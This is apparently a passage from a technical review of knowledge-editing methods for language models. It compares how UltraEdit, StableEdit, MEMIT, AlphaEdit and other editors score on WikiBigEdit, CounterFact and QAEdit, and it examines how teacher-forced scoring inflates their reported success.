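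Some of WikiBigEdit's specificity questions may test facts that the model learns from another edit, because Thede and colleagues draw these questions from both unchanged and changed Wikidata entries. They pair each changed fact with a similar fact that has a different answer. The model should then learn more of these answers as the number of edits grows. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, specificity was indeed higher after 500,000 edits than after 17,000 for both UltraEdit and StableEdit on all four models. On GPT-J, for example, UltraEdit's specificity rose from 37.2% to 47.9%.

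The comparison with unedited models at that length is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues report the same scores for the unedited models, to two decimal places, in the runs of 17,000 and 500,000 edits, so they probably measured those models on only one set of questions.

### Independent tests

Thede and colleagues, who had no editor of their own to promote, built WikiBigEdit. Before editing, the models they tested failed on 82% of the questions and scored especially low on recent facts and facts that rarely appear in training data. They found that editing methods transferred poorly to WikiBigEdit's scale. Retrieval, which looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt, could do better, as could continual fine-tuning combined with merging, which averages the weights of several versions of a model. They published these results in early 2025, before UltraEdit and StableEdit existed, so the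 results don't show whether retrieval would also outperform those editors.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) questioned how researchers score edits. Most papers use *teacher forcing*, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer, "Horacio Coppola", is four tokens long. If the model gets the first token wrong, the test supplies the right one, and the model may then predict the other three correctly and score 75%. When it has to write the answer itself, it continues from its own mistake and may give a different name.

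Common tests also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model adds afterwards. Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped on its own, put instructions before the question, and had another language model judge the answer. They scored six editors with both the common tests and this method on ZsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they took from three established datasets.

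These tests applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, the change of scoring had the following effect.

| Editor | Common scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The 38.5% comes from Llama-2-7B and averages editors whose scores ranged from 1% to 61%. WISE and GRACE did worst, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added false information. Scores also fell sharply on ZsRE and CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

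In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 10% after only 1,000 sequential edits. They did not test UltraEdit, RLEdit or StableEdit, but the scoring problem may affect those editors' results too. Unedited Mistral-7B scored 39.1% on WikiBigEdit in Ma and colleagues' tests, while Thede and colleagues' models answered only 18% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Partial credit for matching tokens could explain much of this difference, although the samples and models also differ.

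Ma and colleagues acknowledge that token matching may not fully capture an edit's real effect. They cite Yang and colleagues and *The Model Agreed, but Didn't Learn* (2026), a paper on "surface compliance" in language models. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem, superficial editing, in which the model gives the requested answer without acquiring knowledge it can reason with.

WikiBigEdit's two-fact questions provide some evidence of this. After 17,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, StableEdit's efficacy was 81.2%. If the model could use each fact independently at that rate and combine them without error, it should answer about 66% of the two-fact questions correctly. It answered 35.0%, up from 26.4% before editing. The model edited with AlphaEdit answered 63.2% of the edited questions correctly but only 0.01% of the two-fact questions, so it had lost the ability it had before editing to answer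 them.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran another outside test of UltraEdit and RLEdit, though they were promoting a competing method. The table gives their results after the 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. The preferred answer is either the new one or the true one, whichever the model gives a higher probability.

| Editor | New answer preferred on edited prompts | New answer preferred on unrelated prompts | Difference |
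|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 10.2% | −3.0 |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 0 |
| UltraEdit | 60.1% | 56.1% | 4.0 |
| RLEdit | 65.4% | 52.1% | 13.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 50.0% | 16.3 |
| AlphaEdit with Norm-Anchor Scaling | 98.0% | 39.6% | 58.4 |

The last column indicates how well the model distinguishes edited facts from unrelated ones. MEMIT scores zero, as expected from a collapsed model that guesses. UltraEdit does little better, even though it answered 77.6% of edited ZsRE questions in the same paper, so its results may depend heavily on the kind of edit. Overlap between similar keys does more harm when the edits insert false answers, as CounterFact's do, and editing one fact at a time loses the cancellation that occurs within a mixed batch. Ma and colleagues did not use CounterFact, so their results don't test this case.

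### Long answers, mathematics, code and safety

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also had the edited models write longer texts. They measured fluency, which falls when text becomes repetitive, and consistency, or how similar the text's words are to those of reference texts. On GPT-J, consistency fell from 29.7 before editing to 15.0 with UltraEdit and 16.8 with RLEdit, but rose to 40.4 with AlphaEdit combined with Norm-Anchor Scaling. Tests that use only short answers might not reveal these drops in consistency.

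Fluency is less informative. The measure penalizes repetition, so nonsense can score well if it is varied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fluency score rose from 339 before editing to 525 after MEMIT had destroyed the model's ability to distinguish the edited facts.

Xu and colleagues tested corrections to longer passages that contained false statements. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the corrected text a higher probability and equals 1 when it gives every word a probability of 1. After 600 edits to Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 1.4 with KDE, 3.1 with WISE and 107.6 with MEMIT. As with teacher forcing, the test supplies all the earlier words, so a low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model would write the passage by itself.

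Cai and Cao's tests of school mathematics problems stop at 1,500 edits. MMLU includes some mathematics and computer science, but only as multiple-choice questions. The ability tests that Ma, Liu, and Liu and Zhu and their colleagues report over longer sequences do not require a model to work through a mathematical problem or write a program, and they do not check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Such behaviour could deteriorate while GLUE scores stay the same, because writing a program or a long solution requires many correct steps. If editing reduced the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, scores on a one-step test would hardly change, but the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would fall from 90% to 37%.
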